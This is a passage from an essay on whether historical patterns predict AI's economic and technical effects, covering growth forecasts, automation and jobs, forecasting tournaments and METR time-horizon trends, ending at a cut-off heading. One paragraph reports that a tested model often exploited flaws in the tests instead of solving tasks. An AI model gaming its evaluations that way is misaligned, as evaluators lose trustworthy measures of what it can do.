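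His own measure has a weakness, though, because yearly swings in income largely cancel over a lifetime. A good harvest raises income for a year, and the next normal harvest brings it back down. After 1850, by contrast, growth averaged about 1 percent a year for six decades. If yearly growth had a standard deviation of 5 points and each year were independent, average growth over 50 years would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and a rise of 0.95 points would be unremarkable. If the swings were instead temporary departures from a stable level, the standard deviation of the 50-year average would be only 0.1 points, and the same rise would be more than nine standard deviations. The right figure is somewhere between these, since plagues affected wages for much longer than harvests did. But population growth kept pulling wages back toward subsistence, which suggests that sustained growth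 would have looked very surprising in 1650, even to someone used to good and bad years.

Old fluctuations also need not limit a new cause of growth, just as the variability of medieval harvests didn't limit the growth that came from steam engines. Clancy has weakened the claim that history makes tenfold growth look ordinary, so anyone who expects such growth now needs an argument about AI itself. He doesn't rule it out. In the earlier Asterisk debate, he put the chance of tenfold growth lasting at least a decade at 10 to 20 percent once AI automates most tasks, while his opponent put it at 65 percent.

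### From land to labor

Another way to use the precedent is to ask what caused the acceleration and whether AI could do something similar. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that English productivity grew by 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. That is only about half a percent a year, too little to explain the growth in output. Much of the rest came from the falling importance of land. The evidence, described in the essay *Explosive growth from substitution*, is that rents stayed almost flat after 1750, even though rapid growth in population, wages and capital should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. The likely reason is that coal and steam power took over work that had needed fields for fodder and forests for fuel.

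The less an economy depends on fixed inputs such as land, the further growth can go before it runs into diminishing returns. In Kremer's output formula, doubling everything except land raises output by 59 percent if land accounts for a third of production, and by 87 percent if it accounts for a tenth.

Today labor is the input that producers cannot quickly increase. If AI replaced labor as coal replaced land, machines could produce more machines, and output would no longer depend on the size of the workforce. According to the essay, the parallel is incomplete because labor's share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s and labor has far more varied uses than land had.

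Removing the bottleneck also doesn't guarantee fast growth. In an economy where machines do all the work, each machine might cost three times what it produces in a year, and 5 percent of machines might wear out annually. If producers invest a fifth of output in new machines, output grows by 0.2/3 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent a year, slightly less than US growth now. If each machine instead costs only what it produces in a year and producers invest a quarter of output, growth is 20 percent. Full automation makes explosive growth possible, but the growth rate depends on how much machines cost relative to their output and how much people invest.

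Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue along these lines. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can turn automation into double-digit growth. They think this requires several things to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI can make, instead of on scarce goods or personal services.
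- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research well enough to make technology itself explode.

They call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be remarkable, since growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would multiply it by ten. They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win with growth of either 2 or 14 percent, so the bet is a fair test of the boldest forecasts but not of their own baseline.

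### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people how likely they thought different scenarios for AI in 2030 were. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. In the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days and runs laboratories with some supervision. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

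Economists assigned a 47 percent probability to the moderate scenario and 14 percent to the rapid one, and the other groups' combined probabilities for the two were similar. Yet the median forecast for annual US growth was only 2.5 percent in every group. That is higher than the usual official and private baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, but close to the historical trend. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 even if AI progress was rapid, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 1 and 7 percent. The study's abstract puts experts' forecast for that scenario at around 4 percent. US growth last averaged more than 3.5 percent over a decade in 1992–2001.

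An 80 percent interval normally leaves about a 10 percent chance of a value above it. Taken at face value, these answers imply only a 1 or 2 percent chance that the rapid scenario occurs and growth exceeds 7 percent.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. Two experts could agree that AI will run companies by 2030 and still disagree about whether growth will be 3 or 10 percent. News of a more capable model would therefore do little to narrow their disagreement.

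The economists relied heavily on history. Several pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity, and some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. Others cited slow construction of power plants, aging populations and work that would still need people. The appeal to precedent repeats the argument from the flat line on Halperin's chart, so the survey shouldn't count as separate evidence for steady growth. The points about construction and the need for people are more useful because they describe what would hold growth back.

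### What the growth figures show so far

Data up to mid-2026 show no explosive growth. Wren-Lewis (2026), in *Signs of recovery in comparative UK economic growth*, finds that the United States has grown fastest among the G7 countries since 2024, largely because of the AI boom in its technology sector. Canada and the UK came next, with output about 2.5 percent above its 2024 average, or roughly 1.3 percent growth a year. A country's past growth rate only weakly predicts its later growth, so two good years are weak evidence about the next twenty. A boom in building AI can also raise output before the finished systems make anyone else more productive.

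Productivity figures give little clear evidence for either steady growth or another acceleration. *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution* reports that US total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital don't explain, grew by 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Fortune (2026) describes the argument that technologies like AI follow a "J-curve", in which heavy investment hides the gains at first, and quotes economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI is everywhere except in the incoming data. Princeton (2026), summarizing a survey of 6,000 executives for a talk by Nick Bloom, reports that about 70 percent of firms used AI. The executives reported little effect on productivity over the past three years but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three.

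Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026) finds some indication in UK industry data that AI is already contributing to productivity, in a pattern like that of earlier major technologies. But measurement problems complicate any such claim. The Week's *What's driving the UK's hidden 'productivity boom'?* reports that one estimate puts UK productivity growth since late 2024 at 1.1 percent a year, while an official one puts it at 0.2 percent, a gap larger than most of the effects researchers are looking for.

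AI companies are growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's increase is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the US economy, which is about $30 trillion. If its revenue kept tripling every year, it would pass $3 trillion in four years and visibly raise national growth. Growth like this would appear early on whether AI was the kind of fast-growing sector Hanson describes, which takes over the economy, or a successful industry that later levels off.

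Bolder forecasts can be checked against national growth figures much sooner than modest ones. With a standard deviation of 2 points in yearly growth, a rise in the average from 2 to 20 percent would be obvious within a year. A rise to 4.5 percent would take about three years to stand out, and a rise to Clancy's 2.8 percent would take about 25.

Other measurements could give earlier notice. If AI is replacing labor as coal replaced land, wages should make up a falling share of the cost of AI services, from chip factories and power stations to the finished software, while those services make up a growing share of the economy. Fast growth with a steady wage share would make AI look more like electricity. *Explosive growth from substitution* reports no known serious attempt to estimate that wage share, although making one requires no guesses about future AI and researchers could study one part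 of the supply chain at a time.

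## Does the history of automation show that work will survive AI?

If AI replaced labor as coal replaced land, output could grow quickly while jobs disappeared. People have feared this many times. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation in 1964. So far, no wave of labor-saving technology has left an industrial country with a lasting rise in the share of people who want work and cannot find it. This record spans 200 years but includes only a few major technologies, so it is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It also covers only the number of jobs, not what they paid or whether the people who lost work found it again.

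### Farms and new job titles

Farming is the largest test so far. The share of American workers on farms fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000. Unemployment was about 5 percent in 1900 and 4 percent in 2000, even though the workforce had grown roughly fivefold. But the change took a century, with farming's share falling by only about 0.4 percentage points a year, and much of the adjustment came from farmers' children choosing other jobs.

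Bank of America's claim that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 goes back to *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). *New Frontiers* compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and estimated that about 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. Bureau staff use the index to classify what people write on their census forms, and the bureau adds a title once enough people report it. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

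The estimate is rough because the bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and it employs a million people, the method treats 600,000 of them as doing new work. In 1940 census records, the number of workers in new titles rises with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. A new title also doesn't always mean a new job. People served wine for a living long before 2010, and many titles mark a new specialty in an old trade, such as electricians who install solar panels. Apollo's *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024) treats new titles as new occupations, which is a stronger claim.

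The figure also implies a rough rate of change. If old titles still accounted for 40 percent of employment after 78 years, their share shrank by about 1.2 percent a year, or 11 percent in a decade. Moving half the workforce into new kinds of work in ten years would be nearly six times as fast, and the record contains no example of that.

### Why displaced workers found new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also lowers costs, which raises demand and creates more work in the remaining tasks. New tasks also appear that suit people better than machines.

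Suppose a table takes ten hours of work and a machine takes over four of them. The workshop then has to sell 67 percent more tables to need all its workers. If the change also creates two hours of new work per table, such as custom design, sales have to rise by only 25 percent. Customers who don't want more tables can spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs in other industries.

These forces don't have to balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

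Autor and colleagues looked for the source of new work by matching the text of US patents to descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do (an automatic mail-processing machine, for mail handlers) and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation provides (a way to strengthen fingernails, for nail technicians). New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation. Automation didn't predict new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. That reduction seems to have grown stronger since 1980, while the benefit from augmentation has not, though Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too crude to settle this. On this evidence, replacement jobs come from other inventions and rising demand rather than from automation itself, so those sources have to keep pace with automation.

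The mechanism also requires that people do the new tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, credit "the generality of human capability" for continued employment and rising wages in earlier waves of automation. For example, a weaver's daughter could learn to keep the accounts of a mill whose looms could only weave. If AI systems learn new tasks as readily as people do, employers could give those tasks to AI from the start.

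If AI surpasses people at every task, people might still find work, but perhaps at very low pay. Suppose an AI system costs $10 an hour to run and handles as many customer calls in an hour as a person does in five. No employer would pay a person more than $2 an hour for those calls. But if computing power is scarce, the same hour of AI might earn $500 designing drugs. Its owner would not use it to handle calls for less than $500 an hour, so a person could charge up to $100 an hour. Wages therefore depend on how scarce AI is as well as on what it can do, so economists can accept that AI may surpass people at every task and still disagree about whether most people could live on their wages.

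### What full employment can hide

Workers can keep their jobs and still gain little from a new technology. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) found that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the 19th century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Over the 60 years from 1780 to 1840, longer than a working life, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent, according to Allen's figures quoted in *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (Conversable Economist, 2019). Wages grew in line with productivity only after the middle of the 19th century.

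Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the explanation that income shifted from workers to owners. He agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but finds that labor's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. A weaver's wage might then buy much more cloth but hardly more bread. On Crafts's account, the period is weaker evidence that machines shift income from workers to owners, though workers still waited a long time for better pay.

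It was not the only such period. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, divides British and American history since 1620 into four phases. Output per worker grew in all four, but average real wages were flat in two of them, the Industrial Revolution and the years since 1970. History is therefore much less reassuring about pay than about jobs.

National averages also hide local losses. When Chinese imports surged into the United States after 1990, they eliminated jobs in towns that made furniture, clothing and toys. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and employment in the most exposed areas stayed depressed for at least a decade. *New Frontiers* shows that new job titles appeared more slowly in the occupations that the imports hit, which is one reason recoveries were slow. Trade caused these losses, but workers displaced by a machine face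 the same difficulty if new work appears in a different city or requires a degree they lack.

### Cash machines and horses

Optimists often point to bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of their work, yet the number of American tellers did not collapse. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, which offset most of the fall in tellers per branch (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93). Wladawsky-Berger (2024) describes how bank employees also moved from handling cash to selling credit cards, loans and investments.

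Teller employment has since fallen by more than a third from its peak, a decline the story usually omits, as customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had automated only one of tellers' tasks, whereas phones removed much of the reason to visit a branch. Looser rules on where banks could open had also contributed to the earlier growth in branches. The teller example is good evidence that a job can survive the automation of one of its main tasks, but it is poor evidence about what happens when a technology keeps taking on more of them.

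Pessimists cite the example of horses, which the economist Wassily Leontief compared with workers in the early 1980s. For most of the 19th century, new technology increased the demand for horses, because railways brought more goods to stations and horses had to haul them from there. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors spread. Anyone who had expected demand to keep rising would have been badly wrong, because the rise depended on horses being the cheapest way to pull a load over a short distance.

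People differ from horses in three relevant ways. They can learn thousands of tasks, while a horse offered mainly its strength. Customers may also want a human nurse, teacher or priest even if a machine is as competent, whereas few people cared whether a horse or an engine hauled their groceries. And people own property and vote, so they could share in the output of machines that replaced them, though this protects incomes more than jobs. People stayed employed when horses did not because they could learn new tasks, and a sufficiently general AI would erode that advantage.

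### The argument in 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) collects statements from both sides of the debate over whether AI will reduce jobs. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that unemployment among 2026 graduates could be the highest in years even without a recession. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI wasn't good enough until December 2025 to do the jobs companies were cutting, and that they were using it as an excuse for layoffs.

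The best argument for optimism is that alarmed forecasters have repeatedly underestimated demand and the number of tasks a job contains. Experience with AI so far gives this some support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI has displaced fewer workers than he had expected by this point. Much work is also physical, or depends on trust and legal responsibility, and cheaper AI services could raise demand for the people who do that work.

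The pessimists' strongest argument accepts the historical record but denies that it applies to AI. Earlier machines left people with the tasks that required judgment, language and learning, and AI is improving at all three. New tasks will still appear, but people may not be the cheapest way to do them. If displacement was already outpacing the creation of new tasks before AI, a moderate acceleration could hold down wages for decades, even if AI can't do everything.

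If, as Andreessen argues, AI could not do these jobs before December 2025, it cannot explain weak hiring in 2023 and 2024. But for the same reason, the absence of mass layoffs in those years would not be evidence that jobs are safe from AI.

### How fast AI spreads

Many optimists rely on a second regularity, that major technologies spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and only about half by 1920. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to benefit from putting a small motor on each machine.

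This regularity concerns timing. Slow diffusion could delay a collapse in the demand for labor without preventing it, and even fast diffusion would do little lasting harm if people kept finding new tasks. Timing still matters a great deal to workers. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year. An occupation that stopped hiring could shrink at that rate without layoffs and would halve in about 27 years, but young people would bear the whole adjustment. Halving it in ten years would force many people out mid-career.

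By one measure, AI has spread faster than electricity did. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers had adopted AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, and AI agents can write some of the software that connects it to a company's systems.

Adoption is a weak measure of effect, however, because it counts a lawyer who polishes emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has handed its contract reviews to AI. Most firms in Nick Bloom's survey of executives used AI but had seen little effect on productivity. Companies still have to reorganize work, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes, which is similar to the rebuilding of factories. The old pattern probably no longer holds for access to the technology, but it may well still hold for reorganizing work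 around it, although better agents could speed that up too.

### The employment figures so far

There is no sign of mass unemployment in US national figures. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4 percent because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. Over a year, hourly wages had risen by 3 percent and prices by 3.7 percent. One economist thought the economy had run out of people to hire, while others were alarmed. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of this is due to AI. For now, AI is also creating jobs, since heavy investment in it has helped manufacturing employment.

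*Canaries in the Coal Mine* provides the most detailed evidence of harm. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors analyzed records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

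The size of the effect depends on what the comparison adjusts for. The table shows how much worse young workers' employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
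| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education changes the results most, but it is unclear whether to do so. If AI mainly replaces knowledge taught in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. If the pandemic harmed graduates in ways unrelated to AI, leaving education out exaggerates AI's effect. Employment in exposed jobs had also boomed early in the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the gap moved by 30 points from its 2020 peak, with 13 points reversing the boom and 17 going beyond it.

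The payroll sample contains mostly larger firms, so it may also overstate the national effect. The gap for 2022 to 2024 is 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, with an interval that includes zero.

Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change this. The two studies are compatible if young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other ones. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by only 2 percent. But Fairlie and Wu used a household survey, which contains few recent graduates and so could miss a moderate effect.

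European studies show a similar split by age. *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), from IAB, the research institute of Germany's employment agency, finds that full-time employment of people over 30 has grown 5 to 6 percentage points more in exposed jobs since 2022. For people in their twenties, employment growth was 1.2 points lower in exposed jobs. This difference is not statistically significant, but it is growing. The institute thinks the weak economy mattered more than AI. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also reports falling entry-level employment in exposed jobs and stable employment overall. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly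 from that at other firms.

Surveys that ask people directly give much smaller numbers. ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026) reports that 29 percent of German personnel managers were not hiring beginners, but only 4 percent of those, or about 1 in 90 of all managers, gave AI as the reason. In a survey of 1,250 American workers described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. Such surveys miss people who were never hired, since applicants rarely learn why a company did not advertise a job.

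Employers have probably reduced hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, with AI as one cause among several. This is only weak evidence about whether new work will replace lost work, as it has in the past, because the early stage of that pattern would look much the same as the start of a permanent decline.

### What a break would look like

The unemployment rate alone is a poor test, because it falls when people give up looking for work. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs is better, since few of them are students or retired. But it can also drop for reasons other than AI. In the United States it fell by about five points after the 2008 financial crisis and took a decade to recover. AI would be a more likely cause if the share fell by several points and stayed down for five years or more while output grew at a normal rate or faster, and if job losses were largest in the occupations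 most exposed to AI.

If AI were breaking the historical pattern, some signs should appear earlier. The gap among young workers would spread to experienced ones, and employers would lay off more people as well as hire fewer. Displaced workers would take longer to find jobs and accept larger pay cuts. Wages would also fall in jobs that AI cannot do, such as cleaning or care work, as more people competed for them. If young people instead moved into other occupations at similar pay, the gap in exposed jobs would be consistent with the historical pattern.

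The most direct test is to see who does the new tasks. Researchers could list the new products and services that companies introduce each year and count the people hired to provide them. The Census Bureau's index is unsuitable for this because it lists job titles that people hold and seldom drops obsolete ones. If new services kept appearing but employed almost nobody, the mechanism that sustained work through past automation would have failed, even if unemployment were still low.

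## How well have past trends predicted AI progress so far?

Employment and growth figures may take years to show whether AI has broken an old pattern. Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked much sooner, and some can already be scored. Other technologies, such as solar panels and transistors, have longer records, so they provide a better test of trend extrapolation.

### Fifty-three technologies

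The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well forecasters can predict these falls. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. A constant percentage fall in cost is a constant drop in its logarithm, and each year adds a random shock with a permanent effect.

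The same model gives the likely size of the error when a forecaster projects the average past change forward. Suppose the record contains *n* yearly changes with a standard deviation of *s*. Over *h* years, new shocks add a variance of *s*²*h*. The forecaster has also misjudged the drift, because an average of *n* changes has a variance of *s*²/*n*, and projecting it *h* years ahead multiplies that mistake by *h*. The variance of the total error is therefore

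*s*²(*h* + *h*²/*n*).

The two terms are equal when *h* equals *n*, so a forecast that reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back has twice the error variance it would have if the drift were known. Short records also give a poor estimate of *s*, so the error bars have to be wider still.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from each past date, using the previous five yearly changes. Their data on 53 technologies yielded 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Costs that fell unusually fast one year tended to do so again the next, and a version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of that effect to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence for the model, but the match across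 20 lead times is better evidence.

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 15 percent. Farmer and Lafond's median forecast for 2030 works out at 15 cents, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to $1.13. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5 percent. Treating the average rate of decline as known and each year's deviation from it as independent would have given 0.3 percent from the same data.

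The back-test slightly overstates how well the forecasts worked. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster halfway through that record could not have known which ones to drop. They report that the basic results don't depend much on which technologies they include. The data also contain several structural breaks, which widened the errors but didn't make the forecasts useless.

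Knowing more about a technology may not improve forecasts of its progress much. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total number of units ever produced, instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than the plain time trend, and that the two methods' errors are usually similar in size and direction.

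The finding most relevant to AI may be that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology that improves by about 10 percent a year has yearly shocks of roughly 10 percent, and one that improves by 50 percent has shocks of roughly 40 percent. AI has improved faster than almost anything in their data, and its record is short.

### A tournament scored three years later

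In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
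| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Much the same advances in language models led to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

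Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that assumed no change nor a rule that extended the current trend, even though this table might suggest that the no-change rule would have done terribly. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 38 questions asks whether some big change will occur, and it occurs in four. The penalty for each question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the change occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

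| Forecast | Penalty on the 34 quiet questions | Penalty on the 4 changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every change | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 30% for every change | 3.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The cautious rule scores better overall even though it does much worse on the four changes. The real tournament had a similar mix, with many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Forecasters were also too optimistic about some climate technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.

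The simple rules' overall record is good evidence about typical questions but weak evidence about the few where something large might happen. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

An earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar split. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found no bias overall. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

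### The time horizon trend

The trend that people now cite most often is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *H* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a *b* of 0.6 would complete about 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 30 percent of 48-hour tasks.

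*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and the seven-month doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The last column below projects each new rate forward from November 2025, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours.

| Period used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
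|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 197 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 110 hours |

The choice of starting year changes a forecast for the following year by a factor of more than five. Forecasts also depend on the choice of tasks. A new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made progress since 2023 look faster although no model had changed.

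On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, used this trend to forecast the time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied slightly under 20 hours, she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, a level the long-run rate would not have reached until August. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

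Cotra also gave a reason the trend might bend upward. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project can usually be split into shorter pieces. If AI agents can do the pieces and keep records good enough to coordinate, then models that manage 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects without any further improvement. Cotra doubts that this will fully work. But she had put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10 percent, and after February she wrote that she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule it out.

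The table gives METR's later estimates, which help show whether she was right to change her mind so much after one measurement. They come from the October 2026 version of the data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 80 percent horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
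| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

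The February jump looks much smaller at the 80 percent level, where Opus 4.6 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also depends on a few tasks. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model scored high on a handful of research problems. Going from 4.9 hours to 7 in two and a half months is close to the trend since 2023. Two months later, Mythos Preview made large gains at both levels, which supported Cotra's revision. METR's fit since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days with this model included, with an interval of 104 to 158.

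By then the test was running out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates have also become sensitive to the choice of curve. If METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even with the better record. Without those odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve drops more steeply and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

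Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR trusts neither figure. As of October, METR's data file listed no horizon for any frontier model newer than Mythos Preview, so Cotra's guess of 100 hours by December may never be properly tested.

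Some people expected the fast trend to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, attributes the trend to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. It argues that reinforcement learning's share of computing budgets cannot keep growing for long, so progress should slow again in 2026 or 2027. This causal argument is sensible, but the time horizon test may no longer be able to show whether it is right.

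Progress on a narrower ability has already outpaced a forecast. Researchers measured how long a task models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this length would be more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That test is nearly saturated too, so the estimate is rough, but even its low end of 8 minutes exceeds the 2028 forecast.

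### A back-test on many benchmarks

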